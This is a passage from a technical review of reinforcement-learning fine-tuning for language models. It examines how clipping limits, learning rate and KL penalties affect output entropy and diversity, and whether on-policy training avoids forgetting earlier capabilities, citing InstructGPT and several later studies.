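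- **Upper limit.** It stops rare tokens with positive advantages from becoming more likely. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, entropy is 0.056 nats. Letting the rare token rise to 0.02 would increase entropy to 0.098, so blocking that rise keeps entropy low.
- **Lower limit.** It stops rare tokens with negative advantages from becoming less likely. A fall from 0.01 to 0.005 would reduce entropy to 0.031 nats, so blocking that fall keeps entropy higher.

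With both limits at their usual 0.2, the upper one has the larger effect on entropy. Park and colleagues showed this by training on random rewards, which contain no information about what to learn. Entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, even with a KL penalty in the loss. In a more controlled test, they copied a model partway through training and applied the same update with different clipping rules. Turning on the upper limit alone lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats, and turning on the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005. These changes come from just one of the many updates in a training run.

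Accurate rewards also reduce entropy without any clipping. In a simplified model of training, Park and colleagues derive the change in entropy $H$ at one position. Leaving out clipping and a factor for how often the position comes up, it is

$$
\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\log\pi_\theta\big),
$$

where η is the learning rate and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. This is the covariance account associated with *The Entropy Mechanism*, a 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues. Entropy falls when the tokens that the policy already prefers also have the higher advantages.

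Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the common token leads to a right answer 60% of the time and the rare one 40%, the covariance between a token's log-probability and its success rate is 0.044, and entropy falls. Swapping the success rates makes the covariance −0.044, and entropy rises. A competent model usually prefers the better option, so RL tends to make it more certain. Park and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues see entropy loss as a trade-off for better performance.

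Park and colleagues' next experiment suggests that the trade-off is not fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math, removing each limit in turn, and averaged the results over four benchmarks and three runs. Mean@32 is the average accuracy over 32 attempts.

| Clipping | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
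| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by 5 points without lowering average accuracy. The drop after removing the lower limit was within the spread between runs. In a separate test of 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with mean@32.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares symmetric clipping with DAPO's higher upper limit and with its own method, which calculates a separate clipping range for each token from a limit on KL divergence. The table shows average pass@32 on three sets of competition problems.

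| Model | Symmetric clip | Higher upper limit | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.4% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.6% | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.0% | 67.5% | 67.9% |

In the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell to about 0.02 nats with the symmetric clip and leveled off at about 0.2 with BandPO. During the first 50 steps with the symmetric clip, up to 60% of all clipping came from the upper limit acting on tokens with probabilities below 0.2. Entropy also fell fastest during these steps, which fits the explanation that clipping keeps rare tokens from becoming more likely.

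The gain from a higher upper limit ranged from 8 points in that model to none in the 7-billion-parameter one, so it may depend on how much entropy the model would otherwise lose. Loosening the limit also carries some risk. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the 1.28 setting crashed their Llama training on math, and according to Li, Wang and colleagues, *The Entropy Mechanism* reported performance collapses after initial gains.

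### What a smaller learning rate can do

In the covariance formula, the change in entropy is proportional to the learning rate, but so is the policy's gain in reward. In the example with answers A and B, the ratio at 99% accuracy would be 238 to 1 at any small learning rate. A smaller learning rate therefore preserves diversity only if developers stop training at a lower reward.

This calculation leaves out the noise and overshooting that large steps cause in real training, so a very high learning rate could still do extra damage to diversity. The *BandPO* comparisons don't test for this because every run used a rate of $10^{-6}$. The accuracy scores from the learning-rate sweeps by Gan and colleagues and by Hou don't test for it either, because a model can keep its accuracy while its answers become more alike. A direct test would train the same model at several learning rates, stop each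 run at the same pass@1, and compare pass@k and semantic variety.

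## Which controls preserve existing capabilities?

Short RL runs often preserve existing capabilities without a KL penalty. The best-supported explanation is that the model learns from responses it has just generated (on-policy training), which keeps it fairly close to the starting model. Adding a penalty seems to help little, apart from providing some stability when training continues through several tasks. When RLHF caused clear losses in capability, training on older data repaired them better than a stronger penalty did.

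### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Scores on several public benchmarks fell despite a KL coefficient of 0.02, a ratio clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 with eight gradient steps per batch, and a learning rate below $4\times10^{-6}$ for the largest model.

The researchers reduced these losses by mixing text from GPT-3's pretraining data into every update, so that training maximized

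$$
\mathbb{E}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big],\qquad \gamma=27.8 .
$$

Training used eight pretraining examples for every RL response, which doubled the training time. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when prompted with a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
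|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text recovered most of the losses without making labelers like the responses less.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without pretraining text. They raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, and used GPT-3 as the reference. SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Adding pretraining text with a weight γ of 20 or more restored the scores. One likely reason is that the penalty acts only on the prompts in the RL run, which came from OpenAI's customers, while pretraining text covers far more of GPT-3's capabilities.

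However, the comparison is weaker evidence against the penalty than it seems. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 58.9 on SQuAD before any fine-tuning, 46.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 48.1 after RLHF. RL started from a slightly different supervised model, so the changes between stages are approximate, but most of the damage on SQuAD probably came before RL. The sweep therefore mainly tested whether a penalty could undo earlier losses. RL itself seems to have done much more harm to the 175-billion-parameter model, but the sweep did not include that model.

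The KL penalty improved the responses. Even with pretraining text mixed into training, human ratings were best at a KL coefficient (β) of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

### Forgetting in RL without a penalty

Later work compared RL with supervised fine-tuning and found that RL causes much less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on math, chemistry questions and tool use, using both methods with dozens of hyperparameter settings. They set β to zero in every GRPO run. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and code (HumanEval).

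GRPO improved accuracy on the new task with almost no change on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing old skills, most steeply in math. GRPO's learning rates ran from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, at least ten times the rate in *DAPO*, so a tiny learning rate can't explain its advantage.

Two design choices probably widened the gap. The supervised answers came from other models (DeepSeek-R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry), so they may have differed a lot from Qwen's own. The comparison also used only models close to the best trade-off between new and old tasks, so a badly tuned GRPO run might forget more.

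### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. They needed hundreds of runs, so they used a small image classifier trained to recognize digits and clothing. They trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. For an image of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so the classifier could reach perfect accuracy in many ways.

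The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained. The researchers measured changes in the outputs on the new task.

| Change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In the language models, KL divergence with the starting model as the first argument gave an R² of 0.71. This fit is weaker but still useful, because developers can measure this KL during training without knowing which old skills are at risk. The low R² values for weight changes are another reason to doubt that a small learning rate protects capabilities by limiting how far weights move.

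If a large KL divergence from the starting network causes forgetting, supervised training on data chosen to keep that divergence small should preserve old skills. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 4, and the starting network answers "4" with probability 0.4, "0" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. The closest policy that is always correct answers "4" 80% of the time and "0" 20% of the time, at a divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats from the starting network. Training on a dataset that labels every even digit "0" moves the network to a policy 2.30 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest distribution for every image and drew labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did.

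This is strong evidence that RL gives old skills no special protection in the toy setting. Retention there depended on how far the final outputs had moved.

### Fresh samples or wrong answers

RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from the policy's own responses, and also in that it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by training with four methods on the chemistry task:

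| Source of responses | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed dataset | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 REINFORCE samples responses from the current policy and trains only on the correct ones, whereas SimPO learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy at a much lower KL, so the deciding factor seems to be where the responses come from.

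There is a simple argument for why. Let $S$ be the set of right responses to a prompt and $\pi(S)$ the policy's current chance of giving one. For any policy $q$ that is always right,

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln\pi(S).
$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the closest policy that is always correct is $\pi(\cdot\mid S)$, the current policy with its wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Keeping only the correct samples produces this distribution, and a policy gradient step moves toward it. Supervised fine-tuning moves toward the distribution that produced the demonstrations, which may be far from the current policy.

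Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating such steps leads to the always-right policy closest to the starting model. The reward-tilted optimum approaches the same policy as β falls toward zero. In this ideal case, a very small penalty would be redundant, because training without one leads to the same policy.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The reward must be 0 or 1, and the model must be able to represent a policy that is always right. The set of possible policies must have a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. Each update must reach its target exactly, or the errors across all updates must add up to a finite total.

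Ordinary gradient steps can violate the last condition. In the earlier example with two right answers, A and B, the theorem would preserve their starting ratio of 9 to 1, but plain gradient ascent raised it to 238 to 1 by 99% accuracy. The effect on KL is small, though:

| Policy at 99% accuracy | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Closest possible | 2.22 nats |
| After gradient ascent on the reward | 2.31 nats |
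| After imitating demonstrations that always give B | 4.50 nats |

The preference for nearby solutions can therefore persist even where the theorem fails. Diversity can still fall severely despite this preference, so low KL does not rule out losses.

### Removing the penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the KL penalty explains RL's advantage. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a number puzzle. They then measured each model's average drop in performance on the other two tasks, as well as on competition math and two safety benchmarks. They ran GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance between new skills and old ones was about the same in both cases, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval.

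Each update immediately followed sampling, so clipping had no effect. In the runs with β = 0, the learning rate was the only one of the three controls active, and at $5\times10^{-6}$ or higher it was not especially small. The exception came on IFEval, the task on which the 8-billion-parameter Llama model forgot the most after GRPO (3.4 points even with the penalty), so the penalty may matter more where RL causes some forgetting.

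In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, on seven visual tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. The supervised runs used ten times GRPO's learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Chen and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate in supervised training reduced forgetting but also left the model worse at the new task, even after more passes through the data.

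Lai and colleagues then removed GRPO's penalty, which had a β of 0.01:

| Benchmark | Before RL | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven tasks | 49.5% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| MMMU (college-level images) | 52.1% | 54.2% | 52.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.5% | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| POPE (objects in images), with reasoning | 86.6% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| POPE, direct answers | 82.2% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

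The MMMU and MMLU-Pro scores are for answers with reasoning. The average for the seven tasks hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that the penalty mainly helps keep training stable. But without the penalty, training on the last three tasks was unstable and they had to restart it several times from an earlier checkpoint, so the 59.5% describes only the attempts that worked. A team that could make only one attempt would have seen a larger benefit from the penalty.

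The results for POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, are harder to interpret. Without the penalty, the model lost 12 points when it reasoned first and gained 5 when it answered directly. It could evidently still recognize the objects, so training probably damaged its reasoning. A retention test with only one type of prompt would have missed either the loss or the gain.

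### A rival explanation

Lai and colleagues attribute RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to differences in which prompts produce updates. GRPO's rewards produce no gradient on problems the model always or never solves, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward the reference answer on every problem. They say this explanation is empirically motivated but not formally proven.

Other experiments suggest that this selectivity is not the main cause. 1–0 REINFORCE keeps updating on problems that the model always solves, yet it caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues also found little forgetting with plain REINFORCE, which does not compare responses within a group. The table shows the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, where negative numbers are gains.

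| Model and training task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 14.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 29.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE also learned less than GRPO in all six cases, which may have made it easier to retain old skills.

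Skipping problems the model can't solve isn't enough to prevent forgetting either. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct responses that the starting model had written, which excluded problems it never solved. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 after GRPO.

That result is also hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. Correct responses from the starting model are samples from the always-correct policy closest to it, the kind of data that worked best in the image experiment. Yet the language model ended up with a KL of 39.3 from its starting point, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. With at most five saved responses per prompt and two passes through them, it may have learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the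 start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent. Generating new samples during training seems to matter even when the original samples came from the right distribution.

### How far the KL rule extends

The link between KL and forgetting is looser outside the experiments that established it. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. A straight line with that correlation explains only about 27% of the variation. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every setting, but the size of the KL was a poor guide from one setting to another:

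| Training run | KL on the new task | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on its own MMLU answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |

A developer therefore can't choose one safe KL threshold for all tasks.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports the rule in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where supervised fine-tuning produced the largest KL and the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the starting model. Its forgetting tests covered math word problems and science questions, so they are weak evidence about more distant skills. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a counterexample in which the RL model had a larger KL than the supervised model but kept more of its earlier skill and more of the internal circuits behind it.

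*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the source of the demonstrations explains some of the variation in forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose style was probably closer to the teacher's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training data, the supervised Qwen model outperformed the models trained with RL.

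A mathematical guarantee requires measuring KL on the old tasks. Let $D_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the average KL per response between the old and new policies on old prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

$$
\text{loss on the old tasks}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{old}}/2}.
$$

If KL measured on old prompts is 0.02 nats, accuracy on them can fall by at most 10 percentage points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound for text that a model generates token by token. KL on the new task gives no such bound, because a model could change its answers to old prompts while barely changing its answers to new ones. The paper concludes that regularizing on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old. This fits InstructGPT, where a KL penalty on customers' prompts failed to restore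 reading comprehension.

### Long, stale and multi-stage runs

The argument for dropping the KL penalty is that on-policy training already keeps KL low. Chen and colleagues' runs support this for two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, but a longer run can drift much further from the starting model. InstructGPT's training was close to on-policy and took about 4,000 gradient steps, and its benchmark scores fell despite the penalty. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even with pretraining text mixed into the training.

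The type of reward may explain part of the difference. With a checker that gives 0 or 1, the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. A reward model can almost always score some response a little higher, so training can keep changing the policy. The distance to the target behavior also matters. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL preserved old behavior when the new behavior was nearby, but the policy began to lose the old behavior as the gap widened.

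The evidence also has a gap on stale responses, since Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study RL that learns from them. It is mildly reassuring that supervised training succeeded with new responses at each pass. By the end of a pass, those responses were probably dozens of updates old or more, compared with at most four in TMax. A model may therefore retain its capabilities when trained on moderately stale responses, provided that training stays stable.

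Training in stages weakens the argument most, because each stage favors solutions close to the policy it began with, which may already have moved away from the original model. An old skill can also become too rare for on-policy training to maintain. If the policy shows a behavior in one of every 10,000 responses, a batch of 512 has only about a 5% chance of containing it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes this problem in a simplified model with one old and one new behavior. A KL-regularized objective can preserve the old behavior in theory, but training may never sample it. Mixing in examples of the old behavior solves the problem without changing the objective. The supervised loss in Kimi K2's RL and the distillation stage at the end of *GLM-5*'s post-training serve a similar purpose.
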